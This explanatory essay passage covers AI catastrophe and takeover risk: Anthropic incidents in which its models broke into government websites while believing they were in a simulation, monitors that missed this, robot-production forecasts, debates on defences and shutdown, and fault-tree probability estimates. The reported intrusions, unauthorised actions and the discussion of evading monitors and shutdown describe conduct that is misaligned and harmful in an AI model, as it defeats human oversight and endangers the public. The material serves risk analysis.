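Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer evidence that the internet was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. The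 research model usually continued the attack in reruns, which suggested that it had originally stopped partly by luck.

The false belief could also mislead an overseer. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and found it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. The company's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. Such monitors would probably be more useful in an emergency than a search of transcripts months later.

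The problem was wider than one faulty test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave it internet access. In October, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026) covered a further disclosure, which included the police tip. Anthropic then turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

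None of these accounts describes physical damage, and copying a database doesn't give an agent control of a power station. To cause damage, an intruder would have to reach a computer that controls equipment, know which commands matter, and get past the safety systems and staff. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an AI might not have to stay in control throughout, because one action could start a failure that spreads through interdependent systems.

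### Directing machines that are already connected

Some owners deliberately connect an AI to their machines, so it doesn't need to break in. In August 2026 Anthropic previewed the Model Hardware Standard, a shared way for AI agents to find and operate many kinds of programmable devices. The planned first users were research laboratories and advanced manufacturers. An agent connected this way can run a pump or move a robotic arm by sending a command.

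Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, reviewed the evidence available by the end of August. They found evidence that robots and automated laboratories could work under limited conditions, but not that they could work reliably and unattended in open-ended ones. Sensors give uncertain readings, movements miss their target and parts wear out. A chemical spill also can't be undone the way a mistaken edit to a file often can.

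Zhu and Cai also found stronger evidence that agents were gaining new ways to act than evidence that anyone could verify the agents' work or recover from their mistakes. They distinguish an agent's permissions from how directly its actions affect the world. A laboratory agent that can run only approved procedures, with devices that physically block unsafe ones, may be safer than an office agent with passwords and unrestricted network access.

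An AI that acts through machines is also limited by what those machines were built and equipped to do. A robot arm fixed to a bench can't leave the room, and an automated laboratory runs out of supplies unless somebody restocks it. Karnofsky expects these limits to matter less as companies seeking profit put AI in charge of large numbers of cars and robots, and perhaps military drones. If they do, an AI that turned against people would already have authorised control of dangerous equipment. Governments and companies can still decide not to give AI that control.

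### Why access is not control

Having enough access would not necessarily let an AI take over. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) argues that hacking, persuasion and biological weapons are all less decisive than many people assume. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, was responding to AI 2027, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In its worst ending, a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 with engineered diseases and uses drones to kill the survivors. Buterin's main objection is that the AI's powers grow enormously while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same, even though the scenario also has medicine advancing fast enough to cure cancer and ageing by 2029.

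On biology, he suggests that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of four, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of three, and modestly stronger immunity by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut spread by a factor of 18, so a disease whose carriers would each have infected 15 other people would infect fewer than one each and die out. Constant monitoring for unfamiliar viruses would also make it hard for a disease to spread unnoticed.

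He expects hacking to favour defenders in the long run, since developers could use the same AI tools to find flaws before releasing their software. He concedes that an attacker would have the advantage for a while if nobody else had such tools. Against persuasion, he proposes that people use AI assistants that are loyal to them and check what they read. Politicians, officials and key programmers would need these assistants most, and equipping them is easier than equipping everyone.

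Buterin thinks a war fought with biological weapons would be extremely dangerous even with all these defences. But a high chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that was already in a strong position. He also says the defences work only if the hostile AI doesn't already run local security forces, can't hack every defence at once, and hasn't persuaded people that they don't need protection.

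Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replies that these conditions fail in the scenario. Nobody there has learned how to make an AI loyal, so there are no trustworthy assistants to hand out. A friendly AI six months behind the hostile one would probably lose. In the same discussion, the researcher Abram Demski adds that AI systems allied with the attacker would be building the defences, and could build them badly or not at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence would be deadly, doubts that defences arrive in time even when they are possible. He asks why, before chatbots were found to encourage delusions, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of them.

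Other participants thought sabotage would be riskier for the AI than this suggests. Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff, proposed that a company's employees could ask human experts for the best defensive ideas and compare them with the AI's. If the AI had missed a good one, that would be evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo answered that a company whose leaders trusted their AI wouldn't check that closely. He agreed with Buterin that a real conflict would probably be messier than the clean victory in AI 2027, but still expected humanity to be in a grim position.

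Most of this argument is about superintelligence, and Buterin's case is stronger for an AI at about human level. Demski argued that a superintelligence would choose a better method of attack than any we can think of, but this is much less convincing for a system no cleverer than the experts defending against it. His point about sabotage still applies, because defenders who rely on copies of the attacking model may get poor help. However, Buterin's air filters and virus detectors won't protect people until they are widely installed, and in 2026 weak passwords were still enough to let a model into a company's live systems.

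## What an AI without a body still needs from people

An AI that took over every data centre in the world would still need somebody to fix the pumps and keep the power on. For now only people can do that, so an AI that killed them all would soon stop running. This is one of the better reasons to doubt that a human-level AI could cause human extinction in the near future, but it is a much weaker reason to rule out other catastrophes.

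### What keeps a data centre running

A data centre's most urgent need is electricity. Workers match supply to demand from control rooms, bring fuel to power stations and repair lines after storms. Large data centres usually have batteries and diesel generators for power cuts, but they typically store only enough fuel for a day or two. Cooling is nearly as urgent. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and they have to shut down within minutes if the cooling pumps and fans stop.

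Equipment also wears out. If 5 per cent of a data centre's chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, about 60 per cent would still work after ten years. But the chips share transformers, pumps and network switches, and a failure in one of these can stop thousands of chips at once.

Replacement chips come from a long supply chain, which Cotra traces back to the specialised mines that produce high-purity quartz. Factories make silicon wafers from the quartz, and lithography machines etch circuits into the wafers. Builders then have to construct data centres for the finished chips and power stations to supply them. Each of these businesses has its own suppliers of lorries, chemicals and spare parts. AI already helps to design chips, but making them still requires a factory.

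An AI that killed everyone before it had replaced all this labour would therefore destroy itself too. It could delay this by choosing a site with its own solar panels, stockpiling parts and compressing itself into a smaller model that needs fewer chips, but it couldn't make new parts once the stockpile ran out.

Cotra points out in a later essay for Planned Obsolescence that no major sector of the economy has ever been able to produce anything without people. Farms have tractors and combine harvesters, but these would sit idle without people to operate them, and everyone would starve. She uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines could produce anything at all by themselves, however slowly. She thinks AI research is close to adequacy and that the production of AI, from mines to power stations, will reach it later. People might not notice when a sector reaches adequacy, because no company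 would hand its whole operation to machines that could barely run it.

### Cotra's definition and forecast

In January 2026 Cotra defined a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with their chips, industry and robots, that could make more copies of itself indefinitely "if every human being suddenly dropped dead". Such a population would have to find new materials and sources of power as the old ones ran out, cope with its own pollution, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

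Ability alone isn't enough either, because an AI clever enough to run a power station through robots might not be able to build and deploy them in time to save the grid if people still ran the power stations. Cotra regards this as an advantage of the definition. She expects AI companies, chip factories and equipment makers to automate their work as soon as they can, and she expects regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks to delay them by no more than a couple of years. Anyone who expects a much longer delay disagrees with her about something important.

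She forecasts that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. By this forecast, if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, AI systems could probably keep running and growing for centuries.

In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Cotra explained how this might happen. She expects that in the early 2030s AI will outperform the best human experts at anything a person can do remotely. Such systems could then direct human workers to build robots. Within a year or two, the robots might be running the chip factories, doing the repairs and gathering the raw materials, and AI would no longer need human labour.

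People who expect slower change usually point to history. Electricity, television and computers each transformed daily life, yet growth in the richest economies stayed at about 2 per cent a year, and large projects nearly always take longer than planned. Cotra points to a longer history, in which growth was perhaps 0.1 per cent a year in 3000 BC and rose sharply with the Industrial Revolution. Both patterns are real, but they are weak evidence about how soon a robot could repair a cooling pump.

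### The debate with Timothy B. Lee

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, by Cotra and Lee, covers the practical obstacles in much more detail. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI and has reported on robots for years, gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never arrives.

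Lee's scepticism comes partly from watching a much simpler robot. Six years before the debate, he visited a university campus where a company called Starship was delivering lunches in small wheeled boxes that travelled at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee doesn't know exactly why, but he suspects a combination of repair costs, human labour for maintenance, and thin profits.

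Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots are of so little use because of inadequate AI rather than inadequate hardware. She thinks AI was also the main obstacle for self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI could make existing robot designs far more useful.

Lee thinks robots' bodies are a serious problem too, especially the hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can make very precise movements. Dancing is fairly easy for robots, but picking up an object without crushing it requires exactly the right force. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, cited Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers don't have sensors that can record what a human hand feels, so they lack the data to train a robot on it. A common reply is that robots could use other senses instead, just as self-driving cars use radar and laser scanners to make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes.

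A robot's reliability may matter more than its hands. Lee concedes that cheap, dependable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned the world's machines to have bigger knobs. But he thinks a working prototype is far from a useful worker. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. A human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals by itself. In a trade press article, *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, Li (2026) writes that manufacturers can now build humanoids at scale but have yet to show that the robots work reliably and cheaply enough to justify it. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, cites an assessment that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans".

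Chip-making also depends on tacit knowledge, which workers have but nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault.

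Cotra's first answer is that companies will already have trained AI on this knowledge, because automating those workers' jobs is profitable. The second is that future AI may learn well enough to work out the rest from textbooks, experiments and trial and error, doing the job badly at first. That would take time. If the AI had to relearn chip-making after killing the only experts, its existing chips would be wearing out while it practised.

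The most important argument is about profit. Lee questions whether a chip factory would produce much more without its human staff, since machines probably do most of the routine work already. Cotra replies that the larger gain would come from building more factories. AI companies are straining the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most advanced chips, and she expects demand to keep exceeding supply. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable but isn't sure automation would make them possible, because Taiwanese expertise may be the limiting factor.

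Profit is a good reason to expect much more automation, but not necessarily complete automation. Lee expects companies to choose a cheap robot bolted to the factory floor and pay a person to carry parts to it. If the robot does 99 per cent of the work, replacing that person may cost more than it saves. Similar small jobs exist worldwide in mines, in crawl spaces and up telephone poles, and some are in industries with far less money than chip-making. Cotra's answer is general-purpose robots. She compares them with language models, which learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time because developers trained them on a broad range of material. It is still unknown whether physical skills will arrive together in the same way.

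Cotra and Lee both allow that an AI could stop needing people without using humanoid robots. Cotra suggests that superintelligent systems might direct laboratory research towards tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks such a technology could take decades to develop. This route depends on abilities well above human level, so it adds little to the danger from a system that can only do a remote worker's job.

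### People with cameras and earpieces

An AI could need far fewer skilled people long before it could do without people entirely. Cotra asks Lee to imagine an AI directing workers who wear cameras and earpieces and do unskilled physical jobs. The AI would supply the expertise, so it wouldn't need trained chip engineers.

Lee thinks such a society could become technically possible a decade or more before robots can replace people cost-effectively, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. He and Cotra disagree about how many workers it would need. Cotra suggests thousands might be enough if millions of robots did most of the work. Lee first says tens of millions and later admits he isn't sure, but he is confident that thousands are too few, because a mine in Chile needs workers at the mine and someone in Taiwan can't help.

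This arrangement would have to continue every day in every essential industry, unlike hiring strangers for occasional errands. It would also make human workers much easier to replace. A power company can't quickly replace engineers who walk out, but an AI that supplied the expertise could direct almost anyone through an earpiece.

### How quickly robots could multiply

In the debate, Cotra mentions production of about 10,000 humanoid robots a year, and Lee says that replacing people might take 100 million robots or even a billion. If annual output starts at 10,000 and doubles every year, it passes 100 million after about 13.3 years. That time depends heavily on the growth rate.

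| Growth in annual output | Years from 10,000 to 1 million | Years from 10,000 to 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every six months | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| Triples every year | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| Doubles every year | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| Doubles every two years | 13.3 | 26.6 |

The number of robots at work depends on how long they last as well as how many are built each year. If output doubles every year and robots last, the total ever built is nearly twice the latest year's output. But if each robot worked for only a week and nobody could repair it, factories making 100 million a year would keep fewer than 2 million in operation. This is why Lee cares so much about repairs. No industry can keep doubling its output forever, and 100 million robots a year would roughly match the number of cars and lorries the world now builds.

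Production has already passed Cotra's starting figure. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate of more than 13,000 humanoids shipped in 2025. Two market research firms give higher figures, with Counterpoint Research reporting 16,000 installed (*Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*) and IDC (2026) reporting more than 18,000. The International Federation of Robotics counted only about 7,000, but it left out consumer and military robots (Reuters, *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year*, 2026).

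Estimates for 2026 differ even more. For the first half of the year, TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) puts worldwide shipments at about 19,100, while Counterpoint Research (2026) puts them at more than 22,000, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. A Chinese industry report claims more than 40,000 for China alone, according to Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026). In the latest figures, reported in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), Counterpoint counts over 16,000 in the third quarter and over 38,000 in the first nine months.

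Counterpoint expects manufacturers to ship more than 50,000 robots in 2026, about three times its figure for 2025. Starting from 50,000, output would reach 100 million a year in about 2037 if it doubled annually, or in about 2033 if it tripled. Forecasters expect growth to slow. IDC predicts 510,000 robots a year by 2030, which implies slightly less than a doubling each year. Bank of America forecasts 1.2 million by 2030, which implies similar growth from a higher start of 90,000 in 2026. That starting figure looks too high, because by Counterpoint's count manufacturers would have to ship more robots in the last quarter of the year than in the first three combined.

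Most of these robots aren't replacing workers. Counterpoint found that over 60 per cent of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data. Manufacturing took 13 per cent and warehousing and logistics 5 per cent, together about 4,000 robots. By comparison, companies installed about 542,000 ordinary industrial robots in 2024. Reuters reports that carmakers, who were early buyers of humanoids, typically have only a handful or a few dozen in each plant.

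Lee thinks that going from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion robots would take 10 to 20 years, which is consistent with annual doubling. He disagrees with Cotra mainly about whether that period has begun, so the doubling calculation doesn't settle the debate. He accepts that manufacturing growth is fairly predictable once it starts, but he doesn't think progress in reliability is. About ten years ago, he says, Waymo's self-driving cars already handled 99 per cent of cases, and nobody could predict how long the remaining errors would take to fix.

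Lee also said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. The tripling in 2026 is some evidence that he was, but it would be stronger evidence if the robots were going to factories and power stations instead of stage shows.

### Whether people could cut the power

If an AI needs people to supply its electricity, people could in principle stop it by cutting the power. Sienicki and Sienicki consider switching off a practical and effective safeguard for a model on known hardware. But it works only if people notice the danger in time, can find the machines involved, and can stop them without causing greater harm.

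Finding every machine may be hard. Several copies of a system might be running in different data centres, companies and countries, and stopping one wouldn't stop the rest. If a system were running at 20 sites and investigators had an independent 95 per cent chance of finding each one, they would find all 20 only 36 per cent of the time. Cutting the power also doesn't erase the weights, so somebody could restart the system later.

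Most of the chips that can run a large model at a useful speed are in big facilities that use enough electricity to be noticed. If a system ran at 20 sites, cutting off 19 would leave it far weaker, even if the last one stayed hidden. Governments that agreed to act together could probably shut down most of the world's AI computing. It is less certain that they would agree, because the same facilities run many other services.

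Sienicki and Sienicki argue that an organisation can have the legal authority and physical access to switch a system off but depend on it too much to do so. If a hospital, bank or logistics company no longer has staff who can do the work without AI, a shutdown does immediate harm, while the danger it prevents may be uncertain. Cutting power to a whole region would do more harm, since water pumps and hospitals depend on the same grid. Organisations can make a shutdown less harmful by keeping independent backup systems, retaining people with the old skills and practising the change-over, but this takes money and effort every year, even when nothing goes wrong.

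People also have to notice a problem before they can stop it. Anthropic took about seven months to find one of the break-ins carried out by its own models, and a system with a reason to avoid shutdown would also have a reason to avoid attention. Some safeguards don't require people to know exactly what is wrong, such as automatic limits on what a system may do and precautionary shutdowns triggered by warning signs. But even a prompt shutdown only prevents further steps. It can't reverse a payment that has gone through or undo work a laboratory has already done on the system's instructions.

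### Why extinction is harder than disempowerment

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, writes that to cause human extinction, an AI would need extinction as an objective, control of the physical systems that create the threat, and the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions. It would also have to keep operating without human support, he writes, because a single blow would be unlikely to kill everyone. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, many of them probably in isolated places. The AI would have to track them down while the society that supplied its electricity was collapsing.

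A system that planned ahead and needed to keep running would have a strong reason not to try to cause human extinction until it could keep itself running without people. This makes early extinction less likely, but not in every case. A reckless system might misjudge its situation, as Anthropic's models did when they mistook the real internet for a simulation. A system whose task ended with the catastrophe would have no need to survive it. People who used an AI to design a weapon might not care what happened to the AI afterwards.

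Dependence on human labour is a much weaker obstacle to disempowerment. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while still relying on people for essential physical work. The workers wouldn't have to support the AI or even know about it. An engineer who keeps a power station running to supply the local hospital also keeps the local data centre running. Throughout history, rulers have depended on the labour of people who had no say in how they were ruled.

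The workers would still have some power because they could stop working. To use it, they would have to know what was happening, act together, and accept that a strike at power stations and on farms would hurt their own families first. An AI that managed their communications and pay could make all of this harder. Their power would also shrink as robots took over their jobs, so any attempt to regain control would be more likely to succeed early.

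The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, argues in its reply to Vermeer that an AI would not need to act quickly once people had lost control, because it could have billions of years to carry out its plans. Extinction could follow long after the takeover, when the AI no longer needed anyone. The Observatory assumes that people would be unlikely to regain control in the meantime. That is doubtful while the AI still relies on millions of people, but more plausible once it relies on a few thousand.

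An AI's dependence on people would not protect everyone equally. Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it. Fifty million is less than 1 per cent of humanity, so an AI that needed that many workers might have little use for most other people, apart from those who fed, supplied and trained the workers. Billions of people could die and the AI would still have the labour it needed. Cotra would like researchers to map the whole supply chain, estimate how many people could die without affecting the AI systems, and track that number each year. If the systems came to need only a few hundred or a few thousand people, they could rely on willing helpers or coerced workers.

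## Estimating the probability of catastrophe step by step

Even if every step towards a catastrophe is possible, the probability of the whole sequence still has to be estimated. Several researchers have tried to do this by splitting the threat into parts, estimating the probability of each and combining the results. The arithmetic is simple, but deciding which parts to include and how far they depend on one another is much harder, and these decisions can make the final estimate several times higher or lower.

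### A small fault tree

A fault tree starts from a failure, the "top event", and works back to the events that could cause it. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, on American nuclear power stations, as the first large-scale use of the method to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure.

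Two events are independent if the occurrence of one doesn't change the probability of the other. For independent events, the probability at an AND gate is the product of the probabilities below it. At an OR gate, it is 1 minus the product of the probabilities that each event doesn't happen. If two independent events each have a 50 per cent chance, the probability is 25 per cent at an AND gate and 75 per cent at an OR gate.

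Take a human-level AI without a body that a company has already deployed. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a catastrophe requires four things:

- The AI turns against its operators (20 per cent).
- It finds a way to act on the physical world on a large scale.
- Monitors miss its plan before it acts (30 per cent).
- An emergency shutdown, once the damage is visible, comes too late (20 per cent).

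The AI could act physically by hiring or persuading people (10 per cent), by breaking into computers that control equipment (10 per cent), or by misusing machines its owners have put it in charge of (20 per cent). An OR gate combines these routes, giving 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.352. The AND gate at the top gives 0.2 × 0.352 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.0042, or about 1 in 240.

This assumes the events are independent, which is doubtful. A race between companies could lead to careless training, inadequate monitoring and reluctance to switch off a profitable system. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of such a race, with the following effects.

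| Condition (all figures invented) | Overall | With a race | Without a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI turns against its operators | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| It can act physically on a large scale | 35.2% | 35.2% | 35.2% |
| Monitors miss its plan | 30% | 70% | 20% |
| Emergency shutdown comes too late | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| All four | see text | 8.9% | 0.07% |

Weighting the last row by the chance of a race gives 0.2 × 8.9 + 0.8 × 0.07, or about 1.8 per cent. That is more than four times the first answer, although each condition is just as likely overall as before. The estimate is so much higher because a race weakens several safeguards at once, when they were meant to back each other up.

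A shared cause has the opposite effect at an OR gate. If hiring and hacking would work only in situations where the AI could also misuse its owners' machines, they add nothing to the 20 per cent chance of that route. The chance of physical reach then falls from 35.2 to 20 per cent, and the first total from 0.42 to 0.24 per cent.

### Barrett and Baum's model of superintelligence

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a much larger tree for a different danger, superintelligence. Its top event is a superintelligent AI causing a major global catastrophe. This happens if the AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world completely, and then acts unsafely. Each of these two events depends on three conditions, and all six must hold for the catastrophe to occur.

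| Condition | Branches and interventions in the model | Relevance to a human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence can arise through self-improvement | No further detail | Not required |
| People build a "seed AI" that can start the process | General AI, a specialist in AI research, or a partial or complete emulation of a brain; review boards could stop risky projects | General AI is one of the branches |
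| Containment fails | Fast or slow self-improvement goes unchecked; the result has no containment or escapes it; confinement, policing by other AI, enhanced human abilities and review boards could help | Confinement and escape carry over |
| Human attempts to make its goals safe fail | No attempt, a mistaken theory, a coding error, sabotage or something else; safety research could help | Carries over |
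| The AI doesn't make its own goals safe | No further detail | Carries over |
| Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely | No further detail | Carries over and matters more |

In this model, a human-level AI is mainly a starting point for recursive self-improvement. If it never improved much, it could still be dangerous, though it would be easier to contain and deter. Bostrom argues that nobody could deter a superintelligence with a decisive advantage, but a system that still needs people to run its power stations has a great deal to lose.

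They also assume, for the purposes of the model, that losing control of the future to a superintelligence isn't a catastrophe in itself. A tree that counted permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe would need another branch for an AI that takes control and then treats people well.

Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities in their model, because they consider many of the values too uncertain to estimate without a lot more research. The model only records whether each event happens. Part of the tree's structure is also uncertain. They list four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI, including stable goals and openness to correction, and join the failures of these measures with a gate marked "AND/OR?". If any one measure is enough to keep the goals safe, the goals become unsafe only when all four fail, but if all four are necessary, a single failure makes the goals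 unsafe. If each measure had an independent 50 per cent chance of failing, the chance of unsafe goals would be 6 per cent in the first case and 94 per cent in the second, so choosing the wrong gate would make the result badly wrong even if the individual probabilities were accurate.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to put numbers on the argument, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), sets it out as a single chain of steps. The paper considers systems that can plan, understand how power works in the real world, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or hacking. Such a system is more capable than an ordinary remote worker in at least some areas, but it needn't be superhuman at everything or improve itself explosively.

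Each probability in his chain is conditional, meaning that it assumes the earlier premises are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
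| Some of them seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounded the result to 5 per cent, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

His reasons are more useful than the figures. He gave the third premise only 40 per cent partly because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many faults and thought training hard against visible power-seeking might remove much of it. The fourth could be false because smaller accidents would have warned people first. The fifth is not automatic either, because a trillion dollars of damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is very far from the end of human control. But he thought a world that had failed to prevent damage on that scale would be in serious trouble.

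Readers can replace any of Carlsmith's numbers with their own. Companies now compete to sell agents that plan over many steps, so in late 2026 one might treat the first two premises as nearly certain. Setting both to 100 per cent and keeping the other numbers the same raises the product to 9.9 per cent. But the other numbers should probably change too. When Carlsmith estimated how hard the problem would be to solve, he noted that fifty years is a long time to make progress on it, and faster AI development leaves less time.

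### Why a long chain can understate risk

Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid whether or not the events are independent, but people find it hard to imagine properly that the earlier premises have come true. In the invented example, monitors miss the AI's plan 30 per cent of the time overall, but 50 per cent of the time when the AI has turned against its operators, because those cases are more likely to involve a race. When the AI has turned and the monitors have missed its plan, the chance that the shutdown comes too late rises from 20 to 52 per cent. Multiplying 0.2 × 0.352 × 0.5 × 0.52 gives the correct 1.8 per cent. An estimator who used 30 and 20 per cent instead would be back at 0.42 per cent, despite multiplying correctly.

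The number of premises can also affect the answer. Someone who is reluctant to give any premise more than 80 per cent will give a six-step argument at most a 26 per cent chance and a twelve-step version of the same argument at most 7 per cent. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this error the "multiple stage fallacy". A conclusion can also be true even if some of the premises are false. For example, a company might release a dangerous system by accident even though nobody found it attractive to use. For this reason Carlsmith regards the product of his probabilities as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, and suggests adding a percentage point or two.

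He checked his estimate by rewriting the argument with three premises, which he gave probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again as a case for safety. Both versions gave a probability of catastrophe of about 5 per cent. He admits that this is only weak reassurance, because he was used to thinking in six steps and knew what answer to expect. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. His central estimate also moved between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood.

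Shortening the argument doesn't solve the problem, because a single strong premise can include several unstated conditions that all have to hold. Carlsmith also had a more general doubt that would lower the estimate. His scenario felt to him like one very specific way the future could go, and he thinks such visions are usually wrong.

### Sotala's many routes

In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Kaj Sotala (2018) writes that the usual story, in which one AI becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world, is too specific to be the only argument for AI risk. Critics can fairly object to its many details, and people who concentrate on it may overlook other dangers. Sotala therefore looks for disjunctive paths, meaning alternatives any one of which could lead to catastrophe.

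In some of the alternatives, an AI could be mediocre at most things but have a "crucial capability", such as skill at cyberattacks, biological weapons or manipulating people. How much skill it would need to be dangerous depends on the defences it faces. Sotala points out that human intelligence is enough to do enormous damage in the right position, since whoever controls a nuclear arsenal could start a world war.

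Other steps concern whether the AI can act freely. It might escape, or its owners might release it to make money or commit crimes, or because they trusted it or thought it deserved freedom. Even a confined AI could in practice be in charge of a company if its advice had always been right and no employee dared to go against it.

Rivalry could also make an AI act before it is sure to win, if waiting would only lower its chances. Sotala imagines a series of such desperate attempts, each doing great damage before people contain it. For these cases he defines a "major strategic advantage" as enough power to cause a catastrophe with ten million or more deaths, a level well short of world domination. This part of his work applies best to human-level systems.

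More routes to catastrophe can raise the total probability, but the increase depends on how much the routes overlap. Suppose five routes each have a 3 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe. Adding these gives 15 per cent. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is 14.1 per cent. If a single rare failure causes all five, and nothing else does, the chance is only 3 per cent. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) states that its four routes to a decisive advantage aren't mutually exclusive, so their probabilities shouldn't simply be added.

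A list can also make each route look easier than it is. One commenter on a forum thread about *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, who admitted to only skimming it, complained that Sotala had left out many things that would have to happen. This is fair as a general warning. "The AI hires people" looks like one item, but it requires several steps, each of which can fail. Someone who gives every item a few per cent because it sounds possible can reach a high total without having examined any of them.

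The two errors bias the estimate in opposite directions, and neither a chain of steps nor a list of routes is right in general. A sensible fault tree for this threat needs AND gates for steps that must all happen and OR gates for alternative routes. It also needs to count conditions common to every route, such as the AI turning against people, only once.

### An identity for existential risk

Both Carlsmith's chain and Sotala's list can blur the difference between a terrible event and a permanent one. Sienicki and Sienicki separate them with a piece of accounting. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI helps to bring about, and E any of the three permanent outcomes: extinction, irreversible collapse or disempowerment. Let Q be the chance that, after C, humanity avoids all three. Then:

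P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

The risk of a permanent bad outcome is the sum of two terms. The first is the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the chance of not recovering from it. The second is the chance of a permanent bad outcome without a catastrophe, mainly through a gradual loss of control. With invented figures, a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, a 90 per cent chance of recovery and a 2 per cent chance of gradual disempowerment give 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.02, or 3 per cent. Most of the risk in this example comes from the second term, which a tree with a dramatic disaster at the top would omit.

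The identity follows from the rules of probability and does not assume independence. It gives no estimate until somebody supplies the numbers, and Sienicki and Sienicki supply none, but it does help to prevent mistakes. For example, suppose a safety measure cuts the probability of a recoverable catastrophe from 9 to 4 per cent and that of an unrecoverable one from 1 to 0.8 per cent. The chance of recovery after a catastrophe falls from 90 to 83 per cent, which looks like a setback even though the measure has made both kinds of catastrophe less likely.

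### What experts and forecasters estimate

Instead of building a tree, researchers can ask people for the final probability. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, 1,321 of whom answered a question about the chance that AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high figures.

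The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 put similar questions to AI experts and to superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Participants could debate one another before finalising their answers. For questions about the distant future, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting other forecasters' answers, because the actual outcomes would come too late to use for scoring.

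| Group | Number | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 1,321 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| Tournament AI experts | 29 | AI reduces humanity to under 5,000 people by 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 88 | The same | 0.38% |
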